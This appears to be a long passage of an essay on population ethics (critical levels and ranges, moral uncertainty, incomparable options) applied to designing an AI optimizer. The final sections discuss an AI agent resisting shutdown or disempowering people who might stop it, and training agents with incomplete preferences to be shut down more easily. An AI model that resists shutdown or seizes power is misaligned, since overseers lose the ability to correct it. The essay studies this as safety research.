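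| 10 billion people at 80; 10 trillion at 10.1 | 900 billion; 201 trillion | 700 billion; 1 trillion | the 10 trillion are better |

With a range of critical levels that includes −10 and 10, the theory avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, which no single level can do. When the critical level c is 10, lives at welfare 1 subtract from the sum, so no number of them can make a population better at every level in the range. When c is −10, lives at 2 add to the sum and lives at −50 subtract from it, so adding the lives at −50 can't be better at every level.

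*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) shows that, to succeed, a range must have an upper end above zero and a lower end at or below zero. Under the theory, merely adding good lives then also never makes things worse. A range from 0 to 10 is therefore enough.

Extending the range below zero prevents a mirror image of the repugnant conclusion, in which any population of terrible lives is better than some larger population of slightly bad lives. With a range from 0 to 10, one person at −50 ranks above fifty-one people at −1. If the range starts at −10 instead, the two populations are incomparable.

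The ten billion excellent lives in the first row are neither better nor worse than the hundred billion at 1. The third row illustrates the weak sadistic conclusion, that any population of bad lives is "not worse than" some population of good ones. A billion people at −1,000 were better than 127 billion at 2 when the critical level was 10, but with the range, neither population is better.

The same thing happens in the power-source example, where one design led to 1,000 children at −50 and the other to 8,000 children at 2. The second design is ahead by 136,000 when c is −10 and behind by 4,000 when c is 10. The optimizer no longer has to choose the design that makes children ill, but the ranking gives it no reason to avoid that design. How it should choose between incomparable options is a separate problem.

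In the last row, the lives at 10.1 are just above the top of the range, so a version of the repugnant conclusion still applies to them, as it did to lives just above a single level.

### What happens at the ends of the range

Blackorby and colleagues called their theory critical-band utilitarianism, and many later writers have treated it as identical to critical-range utilitarianism. Bossert and colleagues show that the two can differ at the ends of the interval. In a critical-band theory, X is at least as good as Y if X's sum is at least as high as Y's at every level in the interval. In a critical-range theory, when the populations differ in size, X's sum must be strictly higher at every level.

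Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 10 inclusive, and we add one person at exactly 10. The sum stays the same at c = 10 and rises at every lower level. The larger population is better according to the critical-band theory but incomparable with the original according to the critical-range theory. The theories coincide only if the interval excludes both ends.

An optimizer could usually make this difference irrelevant by raising welfare from 10 to 10.0001. The difference matters more at the lower end of the interval when that end is zero. If the interval includes both ends, adding a neutral life makes the world worse according to the critical-band theory, but the worlds with and without that life are incomparable according to the critical-range theory. The designers would therefore need to know which theory they had specified.

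Anyone who accepts two critical levels must also accept every level between them, given mild assumptions. Suppose that adding a person at 3 or at 8 leaves a population incomparable with the original. If adding the person at 5 made it at least as good as the original, adding them at 8 would too. If adding them at 5 made it at most as good as the original, adding them at 3 would too. Both cases contradict the supposition, so 5 is also in the range.

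### Lives that are neither good, bad nor neutral

The weak sadistic conclusion arises because a life at 2 is good for the person living it, yet adding it doesn't make the world better. In 2020, Johan Gustafsson proposed a version of the theory in which such a life is not good. In this version, lives inside the range are "undistinguished", meaning they are not good, bad or neutral for the people living them. Lives above the range are good and lives below it are bad.

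A life then improves the world if and only if it is good for its owner. At every level in the range, good lives add to the sum and bad lives subtract from it, so a population of good lives is always better than a population of bad ones. Eight people at 2 are still incomparable with one person at −50, but they no longer count as having good lives.

The lives inside the range can't all be neutral, because any two neutral lives are equally good and a life at 5 is better than a life at 2. Anything better than a neutral thing is good, anything worse is bad, and anything equally good is neutral. Something incomparable with a neutral thing is therefore none of the three, which is the argument for a fourth category.

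We can represent this by giving each life two numbers, its welfare and a fixed amount of undistinguishedness, which is 10 if the range runs from −10 to 10. We add up the two separately, and one population is better than another if its total welfare is higher by more than the difference in total undistinguishedness. Ten billion people at welfare 80 have 700 billion more total welfare than a hundred billion people at welfare 1, but the totals for undistinguishedness differ by 900 billion, so the populations are incomparable.

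Wlodek Rabinowicz had proposed a similar theory, which allows that some lives might be neutral, but Gustafsson's version rules them out. If a neutral life were possible, a slightly better life would be good and a slightly worse one would be bad. The lives in the repugnant conclusion could then be almost as poor as bad lives, and that closeness is much of what makes the conclusion repugnant. In Gustafsson's version, with this range, the worst good life is 20 units better than the best bad one.

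It is hard to believe that no possible life is neutral, because a life with nothing good or bad in it seems clearly neutral. Gustafsson replies that being alive may itself be an undistinguished part of every life, which would make even an empty life undistinguished. He also doubts that a life of constant unconsciousness, which Blackorby and colleagues would call neutral, has any value of the morally relevant kind. His best support for treating being alive as undistinguished is that a life of a few pleasant seconds seems too short to be good, although nothing about it is bad. But someone could agree about that short life and still think that an empty life is neutral.

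The consequences for small animals are worse. We gave a good mouse life a welfare of 0.2. If a mouse can suffer about as much as it can enjoy itself, a mouse in torment from birth to death might have a welfare of −0.2, which is well inside the range. Gustafsson's version implies that this life isn't bad for the mouse. Both his version and the standard one imply that, with the same range, creating a trillion such mice doesn't make the world worse.

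Gustafsson's full theory has one range for moments and another for whole lives. The optimizer subtracts one level for each moment someone lives and another for the life as a whole, and one population is better than another only if its total is higher for every combination of levels from the two ranges. With a range only for moments, a large enough population of people who lived for a few barely good seconds would be better than any other population. With a range only for lives, a very long life of barely good moments could be better than a shorter, excellent one.

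Replacing the level for moments with a range changes the case of the forty-year-old whose next forty years would add 4 to her welfare. An optimizer with a yearly level of 0.125 would kill her. If the yearly range runs from −0.125 to 0.125, keeping her alive changes the sum by between −1 and +9, depending on which level in the range is used, so killing her is neither better nor worse than letting her live.

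### One level, but an indeterminate one

Broome keeps a single level. In *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Vallentyne describes Broome's theory as a version of utilitarianism whose level is positive and vague. On one account of vagueness, we can assert a claim about the level only if it is true for every admissible way of making the level precise. On another, the level is already precise, but we don't know what it is.

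The indeterminate view and the critical-range view give matching results for any two populations. If one population has the higher value at every critical level in the range, it is better on both views. If each has the higher value at some levels, they are incomparable on the critical-range view, while on the indeterminate view it is unsettled which is better.

An indeterminate critical level and a range differ about general claims. Suppose the critical level is somewhere from 0 to 10. If it is zero, the repugnant conclusion is true, and if it is positive, the sadistic conclusion is true. Someone who believes in an indeterminate level therefore has to accept that one of the two is true, even if it is unsettled which. With a range, both are false, which gives someone choosing between the theories a reason to prefer the range. The difference matters less to an optimizer, which compares particular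 populations and would count the same changes as improvements under either theory.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome objects that the neutrality produced by a range is "greedy". Adding a person whose wellbeing falls inside the range can cancel a gain or loss elsewhere, whereas we would expect a neutral addition to leave it unchanged.

Thornley gives an example in which the critical level c ranges from 0 to 4 and one person has a welfare of 20. We lower that person's welfare to 19 and add someone at 2. The sum of each person's welfare minus c rises from 20 to 21 when c is 0 and falls from 16 to 13 when c is 4, so the two populations are incomparable. Yet the new one should be worse, because lowering the first person's welfare is bad and adding the second person is supposedly neutral. We can keep lowering the first person's welfare by 1 and adding another person at 2, and the result will never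 be worse than the original population.

Small animals make the problem much larger because there are so many of them. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and an optimizer can carry out a project that raises total human welfare by 10¹². That is 125 for each of eight billion people, more than the welfare of an entire good life. The project also causes 10¹² insects to be born, each with a welfare of 0.1.

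| | c = 0 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to people | +10¹² | +10¹² |
| New insects | +0.1 × 10¹² | −9.9 × 10¹² |
| Total change | +1.1 × 10¹² | −8.9 × 10¹² |

The change in value is positive at one end of the range and negative at the other, so the project no longer counts as an improvement, even though people gain enormously, nobody loses, and the insects' lives are slightly good.

About 101 billion new insects would cancel the gain. On the earlier estimate of 80 quadrillion ant births a year, ants produce a trillion young in less than seven minutes.

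A world where eight billion people have a welfare of 80 isn't better than one where they all have neutral lives if the first world also contains 65 billion more insects at 0.1. That is only about three insects for every million ants alive today. Decisions about farming, forests or the climate could easily change insect numbers by more than that. This objective gives an optimizer very little guidance, because it can't rank most of the important options.

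The range removes the direct reason to stop ants from breeding. Preventing the birth of an ant at 0.1 changes the sum by between −0.1 and +9.9, so a world without that ant isn't better. But when the range starts at zero, adding insects can cancel a human gain much more easily than preventing their births can. If the same human gain came with a trillion fewer insect births, the sum would rise by 0.9 × 10¹² when c is 0 and by 10.9 × 10¹² when c is 10, which would be a clear improvement. An optimizer that accepted only clear improvements would therefore favour projects that reduced the number of insects.

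Extending the range down to −10 removes this bias, because the sum then falls by 9.1 × 10¹² at the lower end. But the optimizer would lose its reason to accept the gain in that case too. The designers could give insects a much narrower range than people, although Williamson extends his dilemma about species to ranges.

Thornley notes that several philosophers, including Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Gustafsson, accept that the theory is greedy. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that "neither good nor bad" doesn't mean "neutral". If adding a life is undistinguished, we shouldn't expect it to leave the value of everything else unchanged. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the insects still cancel the human gain, and anyone who found that result absurd before will probably still find it so.

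### Would a different threshold help?

The class of theories in Bossert and colleagues' thresholds paper includes critical bands as a special case. Each theory has a single critical level, α, and a threshold, h(k), that depends on the difference in population size, k. One population is at least as good as another if its critical-level sum exceeds the other's by at least h(k). If neither population meets this condition, they are incomparable. The threshold for k + j extra lives can't exceed the sum of the thresholds for k and j. Otherwise, X could be better than Y, and Y better than Z, without X being better than Z.

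A critical band from 0 to 10 is the same as a critical level of 5 with a threshold of 5 for each extra life. In the insect example, the sum at a level of 5 falls by 3.9 × 10¹², which is less than the threshold of 5 × 10¹², so the two outcomes are incomparable, as before.

The paper also introduces theories whose threshold stays constant however many lives are added. A trillion insects would then no longer raise the threshold, which seems promising as a way to avoid greed. With a critical level of 5 and a constant threshold of 1,000, however, the project with the insects is simply worse, because the fall of 3.9 × 10¹² far exceeds the threshold. The sadistic conclusion also returns. Adding one person at −50 contributes −55, while adding 352 people at 2 contributes −1,056, so adding the one who suffers is better because the difference of 1,001 exceeds the threshold.

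Bossert and colleagues prove that avoiding the sadistic conclusion requires h(k) to be at least k times the size of α. A constant threshold can meet this condition only if α is zero, but then the repugnant conclusion follows. For example, ten billion people at 80 have a total of 800 billion, so with a threshold of 1,000, a population at 1 is better once it has 800 billion plus 1,000 people.

The paper's theorem on the repugnant conclusion wrongly classifies this case as safe. The theorem requires only that the threshold be positive for every k when α is zero, but the threshold per extra life must also stay above some fixed positive amount as k grows. The error doesn't affect critical bands, because their thresholds rise in proportion to k.

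With that correction, a theory in this class can avoid both conclusions only if its threshold grows at least in proportion to the number of extra lives. Enough lives of low positive welfare will then cancel any gain, so every theory in this class that avoids both conclusions is greedy.

### Thornley's other objections

Thornley raises six objections to theories based on a critical level or a critical range, and argues that every version faces at least three of them. Two of the six are sadism and greed, and another three concern how much can depend on a tiny difference.

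Suppose the critical level is 10 and two long, eventful lives have welfare levels of 10.01 and 9.99. They differ only by a sweet and a sore finger. Enough lives at 10.01 are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough lives at 9.99 are worse than any population of awful ones. One life at 10.01 is better than any number at 9.99. Thornley finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter so much in a life full of great joys and sorrows.

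A range from 0 to 10 makes the break less severe, since one life at 10.01 is only "not worse than" any number of lives at 9.99. But the break now also occurs between lives that contain nothing bad. For example, some people might sleep dreamlessly except for a period of happiness. A billion such lives with happiness worth 9.99 each are not better than one with happiness worth 10.01, although together they contain almost a billion times as much happiness.

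Greed also becomes harder to accept when the added lives contain nothing bad. Suppose ten billion people at 80 share the world with 162 billion beings whose lives consist of slight pleasure worth 0.1, so nobody has a bad life. With the same range, this world isn't better than one in which ten billion people all have bad lives, with a welfare of −80. This is because, at c = 10, the first world's sum is about −904 billion and the second's is −900 billion.

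The remaining objection is that a range creates incomparability only between populations of different sizes. Thornley compares a turbulent life of great highs and lows with a drab life of Muzak and potatoes. Neither may seem better, even after ketchup slightly improves the drab life. If the two lives were equally good, the ketchup would have made the drab one better than the turbulent one, so they must be incomparable. A range can't explain this, because the critical level c cancels out when each option contains one life.

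Even for populations of different sizes, the range may have to be very wide to match our judgements. Thornley thinks that ten wonderful lives and a hundred very good ones could be incomparable. If the wonderful lives have welfare 80 and the very good ones 60, the range has to reach almost 58, so adding someone at 57 would not improve the world.

### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley's alternative places the imprecision inside each life. In the simplest version, a life has a quantity of happiness, h, and a quantity of suffering, s, and there is no precise rate at which one makes up for the other. If r is the weight on happiness, the value of a life is

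r × h − (1 − r) × s,

and the value of a population is the sum over its lives. One population is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high for every admissible r, say from 0.4 to 0.6.

A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is then incomparable with one that has 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering. The first life scores 1 and the second 0.4 when r is 0.4, but the first scores 2 and the second 3.6 when r is 0.6. The theory can therefore explain why the drab and turbulent lives are incomparable. The more suffering a life contains, the wider the range of happiness over which the theory leaves unsettled whether the life is good or bad. A life with 6 units of suffering is bad if it has at most 4 units of happiness and good if it has at least 9, while a life with no suffering is good if it has any happiness.

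A life improves the world exactly when it is good for the person living it, so the theory avoids both the sadistic conclusion and its weak version. Empty lives contribute zero at every exchange rate, so they can't cancel anything. Only lives that contain something bad can cancel a gain, so a purely happy life can't.

Thornley's paper doesn't discuss animals, but his formula makes the insect example much less troubling. Suppose humans gain 10¹² units of happiness, and each new insect has 0.3 units of happiness and 0.25 of suffering. Each insect contributes between −0.03 and +0.08, so a trillion insects change the total by between −0.03 × 10¹² and +0.08 × 10¹². The human gain is worth at least 0.4 × 10¹², so the project is still an improvement. It would take more than 13 trillion insects to cancel the gain, instead of about 101 billion. But 13 trillion is still far fewer than the number of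 ants on Earth, so greed remains possible when an option affects a large share of all insects.

The drawback is that the repugnant conclusion returns. A life with a tiny amount of happiness and no suffering is good, so enough such lives are better than any population of wonderful ones. Thornley argues that this is easier to accept than it sounds. When we imagine such lives, we tend to picture ourselves living on Muzak and potatoes. We would be bored, and boredom is a kind of suffering, whereas the lives in question are more like dreamless sleep with a single sweet added.

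That may reassure someone thinking about human beings, who can hardly live without suffering. But an optimizer that can design digital minds or small animals could create beings that feel slight pleasure and nothing else. If these beings yielded more happiness per unit of resource than people do, the optimizer would fill the world with them, just as a total utilitarian optimizer would.

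## How would an optimizer choose when the level is uncertain or options cannot be ranked?

Designers might not give an optimizer a single critical level, either because they don't know which level is right or because they have concluded that no single level is right and chosen a range instead. If they are uncertain, the optimizer can weight each level by how likely it is to be right and still rank every option. A range can leave two populations incomparable, in which case the optimizer must still act even though no further discovery will show which is better.

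### Doubt acts like an average level

In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) examine what happens if we treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. We multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by our credence, or degree of confidence, in that theory, then add up the results. They call this sum expected moral value.

Suppose the optimizer has credence p₁ in the level c₁, p₂ in the level c₂, and so on, with the credences adding up to 1. The expected contribution of a life at welfare w is

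p₁(w − c₁) + p₂(w − c₂) + … = w − (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …).

The expression in the last brackets is the average of the levels, weighted by credence. An optimizer that maximizes expected moral value therefore ranks populations as if it were certain of the average level. With equal credence in 0 and 10, it uses a level of 5. Greaves and Ord give the example of 40% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in a positive critical level, which has the same effect as 50% credence in a critical level one fifth as high.

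If an optimizer has 99% credence that the critical level is 0 and 1% that it is 10, the average is 0.1. Adding an insect with a welfare of 0.001 then contributes −0.099, although the optimizer is 99% sure that the insect's life makes the world better. Uncertainty about the level also doesn't prevent the sadistic conclusion, since the optimizer uses a positive average just as it would use a known positive level.

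An optimizer that is uncertain about the critical level has a reason to investigate, unlike one that is certain of the average level. Suppose it could create a billion lives at welfare 4 and has equal credence in critical levels of 0 and 10. If it has to decide now, it uses a level of 5 and creates nobody. If it could first find out which level is right, it would have a 50% chance of creating the lives and gaining 4 billion, so the expected gain from finding out is 2 billion. But finding out may be impossible, because the axioms behind the theory don't determine the level.

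### Should a 1% credence have so much power?

The 20 quadrillion ants in the earlier example each have a welfare of 0.001. If the optimizer has no credence in the higher critical level of 10, the ants add about 31 times as much to the sum as eight billion people with a welfare of 80. If it has 1% credence in that level, the ants subtract about 3,100 times as much as the people add.

The sign changes at a credence of 0.01%, where the average level is exactly 0.001. The optimizer would gain by breeding ants at 0.009% and by sterilizing them at 0.011%. In both cases the ants still outweigh the people by about three to one. I doubt any designer could say which of the two credences they held.

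The optimizer could instead follow whichever theory it finds most likely, an approach called "My Favourite Theory". It would then ignore a 1% credence in a critical level of 10. Greaves and Ord object that an agent whose favourite theory has only 10% of its credence might choose something it is 90% sure is much worse. They add that the result depends on how we divide views into separate theories. This second objection is especially serious for critical levels, because the level can be any number. An optimizer with 40% credence in exactly zero and 60% spread over levels between 9 and 11 would follow zero, but it would switch if we counted everything from 9 to 11 as one theory.

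Another approach keeps all the theories but changes the scale on which we compare them. So far we have assumed that a unit of welfare is worth the same at every critical level, which is natural because all these theories agree on the value of making an existing person better off. Some philosophers would instead rescale each theory's values so that every theory has the same gap between its best and worst options, which gives them all equal influence.

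Suppose an optimizer has 60% credence in a critical level of 0 and 40% in a level of 10, and can add either nobody or one person with welfare 1. On the common scale, it uses a level of 4 and adds nobody. If we instead equalize the distance between the best and worst options under each level, the level with 60% credence decides the choice, and the optimizer adds the person. Now give it a third option, to create ten people with welfare −80 each. With a level of 0, the options range in value from −800 to +1, and adding the person at 1 is a gain of 1/801 of that range. With a level of 10, they range from −900 to 0, and adding the person is a loss of 1/100 of the range. The loss is larger after weighting by credence, so the optimizer adds nobody. The third option reverses the choice even though the optimizer would never choose it. Greaves and Ord mention this dependence on the available options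 as a drawback. Equalizing over all possible options would avoid it, but they note that this is hard to define.

The same arithmetic lets critical-level theories outweigh their rivals even at low credence. Greaves and Ord imagine that the present generation could lower the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion people per century, the sacrifice saves 700 million lives in expectation. The net gain under total utilitarianism is 99 times the loss under a theory that counts only existing people, so total utilitarianism prevails if its credence is more than about 1% of the other theory's.

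If everyone's welfare is 80, a critical level of 10 lowers the figure of 99 to about 86. But if future people would have a welfare of 5, each of them subtracts 5 from the total, and the optimizer has a reason to favor extinction. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that mediocre future lives or a high critical level could reverse their conclusions. They think it reasonable to suppose that future people's welfare would be above the average of the plausible critical levels, which may be true, but the same assumption is plainly false for ants.

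Greaves and Ord take seriously the possibility that results like these count against maximizing expected moral value. Nobody should set cats on fire for fun because of a minute credence that this is extremely good, and few of us would hand a wallet to Pascal's mugger. But we do insure our houses against fires that will probably never happen. They think their extinction case is more like insurance, since an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in total or critical-level views.

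A 1% credence in a level of 10 also seems more like insurance, at least when the choice concerns people. The ants are a harder case because there are so many that a credence of one in 10,000 is enough to determine what the optimizer does. As with the nematodes, ignoring very small credences would only make the decision depend on the cut-off.

Maximizing expected moral value also leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion. With an average critical level of 0.1, 80 trillion lives at welfare 0.11 outrank ten billion at 80. Greaves and Ord find it much more plausible to reject this result, because it follows even for someone with only a tiny credence in critical-level views. However, they would change the method only for extreme cases. A designer who mostly accepts total utilitarianism but gives a little credence to higher levels gets an awkward level like the one in the mouse example, which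 counts small animals as losses but hardly limits the repugnant conclusion among people.

### Choosing when nothing is best

An optimizer that found averaging across critical levels too risky might count one population as better than another only if the first was better at every level to which the optimizer gave some credence. Its uncertainty would then work like a critical range, and often no option would be better than all the others.

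The usual rule for such cases permits any option that no other option beats. Suppose the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 10 and the optimizer manages farming in a region. It has three options. Irrigating dry land helps people and leads to more insects. Spraying pesticide harms people and prevents insect births. Flooding farmland harms people and produces a great many insects. Each insect has a welfare of 0.1. The table gives changes in billions.

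| Policy | Change in people's welfare | Change in insect births | Change in sum at c = 0 | Change in sum at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrigate | +1 | +1 | +1.1 | −8.9 |
| Spray | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | +8.9 |
| Flood | −1 | +30 | +2 | −298 |

Of any two policies, one is better at a critical level of 0 and the other at a critical level of 10, so the rule permits all four. Two of them reduce human welfare by a billion units, the total in 12.5 million good human lives. One of those two benefits only insects, and the other benefits no one. Large decisions can easily change insect numbers by this much, so cases like this would be common.

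Searching for better options may not settle the choice. Suppose the optimizer finds a way to irrigate without affecting insects, so that people gain a billion units of welfare and nothing else changes. This is better than doing nothing, but it isn't better than spraying or flooding. A stricter rule would permit only options that rank highest at some level within the range. Flooding still ranks highest at levels close to zero, and spraying at levels above 2.1, so this rule permits both.

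The rule does exclude waste, but that is a very weak constraint on an agent with power over an entire population. For example, if the optimizer can spray and cause people a loss of one billion, it may not choose a method that prevents exactly the same births with a loss of two billion.

### Permitted steps to a worse result

When an optimizer makes several choices in a row, the rule can permit waste. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and the optimizer plans to create a million people at 5. This changes the sum by +5 million at c = 0 and −5 million at c = 10, so the rule permits it. Before any of these people exist, the optimizer can cancel the plan, but doing so would lower one existing person's welfare by 1. Compared with going ahead, cancelling changes the sum by −5,000,001 at c = 0 and +4,999,999 at c = 10, so the rule permits that too, even though the two choices together only make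 one person worse off.

If the optimizer cancels, the same people exist as at the start, but one of them is worse off by 1. This outcome is worse than the starting point at every critical level in the range. If this happened eighty times to the same person, that person's welfare would fall from 80 to zero without anyone being added to the population.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a money pump, because in the standard version a trader extracts money from someone by offering a series of swaps. No trader is needed here. Governments often start and cancel projects, and an optimizer that shaped populations for centuries would have many opportunities to do the same.

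The rule allows the optimizer to lose in this way but doesn't force it to. A more complex sequence of choices does force a loss if the optimizer also refuses to risk a worse result when it has no chance of a better one.

1. The optimizer can keep the present population at a cost of 1 to someone, or wait.
2. If it waits, it can keep the present population at a cost of 2, or wait again.
3. If it waits again, it can create the million people at no cost, or wait once more.
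4. Finally, it chooses between keeping the present population at no cost and creating the million people at a cost of 1.

We can work out what the optimizer will do by reasoning backwards from the last step. At step 4 it might choose either option. Waiting at step 3 therefore risks creating the million people at a cost and can't lead to anything better than creating them for free, so the optimizer would create them at step 3. At step 2 it would then be choosing between paying 2 and creating the million people, and might do either. Waiting at step 1 therefore risks paying 2 and can't lead to anything better than paying 1, so the optimizer pays 1 immediately, although it could have kept the present population for nothing by waiting until the end.

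The further principle is open to doubt. The optimizer controls its own later choices, so it could wait three times and then keep the present population. An agent that guards against its own future choices seems to have a self-control problem, and incomparability need not be the cause of that problem.

This matters for the claim that any sufficiently capable AI agent will end up with complete preferences, which would rule out an objective with a critical range. The 2023 post *there are no coherence theorems* argues that the claim doesn't follow from mathematics alone, because money-pump arguments rely on substantive assumptions. It also argues that one assumption in the argument for completeness is likely to be false.

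### Whole plans and refused options

One remedy is for the optimizer to choose between whole plans. At the start, it would compare the final results of every available plan and discard any plan whose result is worse than another's. It would rule out planning a million lives and then cancelling them, because that is worse than never planning them. In the four-step case, it could plan to wait until the end and keep the present population.

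It then has to stick to the plan, even at a step where departing from it would be no worse than continuing. Defenders of complete preferences object that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. A designer might not mind, as long as the optimizer follows the plan. A more practical problem is that plans cover only the options the optimizer foresees. If it starts to create the million people and then gets an unforeseen chance to cancel, it has to plan again from there. Cancelling is then incomparable with going ahead, so the loss is possible again.

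The optimizer could also remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them. This rule doesn't require foresight. When the optimizer chose to create the million people, it turned down the present population with no loss, so it can't later accept the present population with a loss of 1.

The rule can force the optimizer to continue a project that it began for no particular reason. Suppose that, after work begins, it turns out that going ahead would lower existing people's welfare by 50,000 units, while cancelling would still lower it by only 1. The rule forbids cancelling because that remains worse than what the optimizer refused at the start. Going ahead is not worse than anything it refused, so the optimizer goes ahead and existing people lose 50,000 units.

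Remembering refused options also doesn't prevent some losses. Suppose the optimizer decides to create a million people at 5, and later declines to create a different million people at 6. Each choice is permissible on its own. But if it had declined the people at 5 and created the people at 6, there would be just as many people and a million more units of welfare. The memory rule doesn't prevent this loss, because the optimizer was never offered the two groups together and so never turned down the better combination. To avoid the loss, it would have had to plan both decisions together.

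Some critics say, with some justification, that an agent with such a memory behaves no differently from one with complete preferences. An optimizer that creates people at 5 and then refuses to cancel behaves like one with a critical level below 5. If it had happened to choose the other way at the start, it would have behaved like one with a level of 5 or above. The designers chose a range because they didn't think any single level was right, but the optimizer's arbitrary early choices can still commit it to acting on one, at least within a project.

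### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function that ranks every possible outcome, because theorems like Arrhenius's show that any such ranking of populations violates at least one strong ethical intuition. His argument covers fairly ordinary systems as well as very powerful ones. For example, software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests makes trade-offs between patients' length of life, quality of life and fertility.

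Eckersley considers several ways to avoid the problem and finds them inadequate. Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the theorems apply to learned rankings too. Combining theories by weighting them doesn't help either, he argues, citing Greaves and Ord, because the repugnant conclusion tends to return. Some philosophers argue that we should accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

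His alternative is to make the objective itself uncertain. One version lets the system judge that two outcomes can't be ranked. He proves that if an impossibility theorem constructs a cycle, with each population supposedly better than the one before and the first better than the last, then breaking the cycle requires making at least two of the comparisons uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the others would still rank its two populations by transitivity.

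The three-step argument for the repugnant conclusion starts with one person at welfare 80, adds 79 people at 1, and then gives all eighty a welfare of 2. Rejecting the conclusion means ranking the one person at 80 above the eighty at 2, which completes a cycle. With a critical range from 0 to 10, adding the 79 people is neither better nor worse than not adding them, nor equally good, and the same is true of the eighty at 2 compared with the one at 80. Only the step from unequal to equal welfare remains an improvement. The range therefore leaves exactly two pairs unranked, the fewest that Eckersley's theorem allows. Eckersley mentions Broome's vague level as another theory that appears to meet his requirements.

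In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each claim that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of n comparisons, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong, because every complete ranking contradicts at least one of them and the probabilities of error therefore add up to at least 1. The cycle above has three comparisons, so at least one must have a one-third or greater chance of being wrong. If the system is uncertain only about the critical level, that minimum rises to 50%, because equalizing and raising welfare is an improvement at every critical level and all the error therefore falls on the other two comparisons.

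This kind of uncertainty makes a difference only if the system does not maximize expected value. A system that does will rank everything by the average level, which produces the complete ranking that Eckersley wanted to avoid. He suggests other rules, such as taking the action most likely to be best if its lead in probability is large enough, and otherwise asking for supervision. With 99% credence in a critical level of 0 and 1% in a level of 10, an optimizer following this rule would count the insect at 0.001 as a gain, since the lead is 98 percentage points. The rule prevents a small credence from determining the ranking, but it also ignores how much is at stake, which was the reason for weighing theories.

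Eckersley lists what a system could do when it can't rank its options, and admits that none of the possibilities is ideal.

- It could do nothing. For an optimizer in charge of a population, though, doing nothing is one of the options it can't rank. In the farming case, insects go on being born whether it acts or not.
- It could choose at random. In the farming case, two of the four policies harm people, so there would be a 50% chance of harm each time.
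- It could treat the options as equally good. But then the present population would be as good as creating a million people at 5, which would be as good as cancelling at a cost of 1, so losing 1 for nothing would make no difference.
- It could search for a clearly better option, do research to break the tie, or ask a person. Asking seems the most sensible of these, although surveys suggest that people don't agree about adding lives either.

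He ends by conjecturing that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The idea is that an agent that isn't sure what is right will be more willing to let others act. He offers no proof, and a critical range is a difficult case for the second conjecture. At every level from 0 to 10, an optimizer can do better with more resources, for example by creating lives at 80. Anyone who tried to stop it would therefore be a threat at every level, and the exception would apply to them.

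### AI agents with incomplete preferences

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that some choices are beyond any AI system. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. In her example, neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastes better, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not make it taste better than the sorbet. Goodman argues that machine learning cannot represent this relation because it needs an objective function that turns every result into a single number, and one number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. On this view, only people can settle such choices, by committing themselves to one of the options.

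A critical range seems to me to show that a machine can represent options that can't be ranked. A computer can easily calculate two sums for each population and report that neither population is better. It can't calculate which one to choose, but neither could a person doing the same sums. People may have the authority to commit themselves to an option, which is a reason to leave the decision to them, but it isn't evidence that a machine couldn't represent the lack of a ranking.

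Chang's whipped cream and Thornley's ketchup examples are what decision theorists call small improvement arguments. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that this is one of three similar kinds of argument and work out exactly when such arguments show that a ranking is incomplete. They conclude that these arguments need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are a problem only if the ranking is complete. This supports designers who want to leave some populations unranked, but it leaves open how the optimizer should choose among them.

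Other recent work deals with the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI agent that pursues its goals effectively without preventing people from switching it off or causing them to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can defer to that person. (Non-Archimedean utilities allow some goods to take priority over any amount of others, like the absolute priority for humans considered earlier.) Deferring makes sense in such a game because the person may know something that the AI system doesn't. Doubt about the critical level is different because the person who can switch the system off probably doesn't know the right level either.

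Thornley, who objects to critical ranges, has also proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents easier to shut down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues build on this proposal by training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs has one less reason to resist being switched off. The agents move around simple grid worlds, where they can press buttons to make the game last longer. The reward encourages them to be useful within whatever length they get, and to make each available length equally likely.

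We could imagine an optimizer designed along the same lines, with preferences only between populations of the same size. This would be equivalent to a critical range with no upper or lower limit. The optimizer would still prefer eighty people at 2 to eighty people at 1, but it would have no reason to create ants or to prevent their births. It would also have no objection to adding a million people at −50. If the designers also copied the training goal, the optimizer would make every available population size equally likely, so chance would decide whether humanity had a thousand members, ten trillion, or none.
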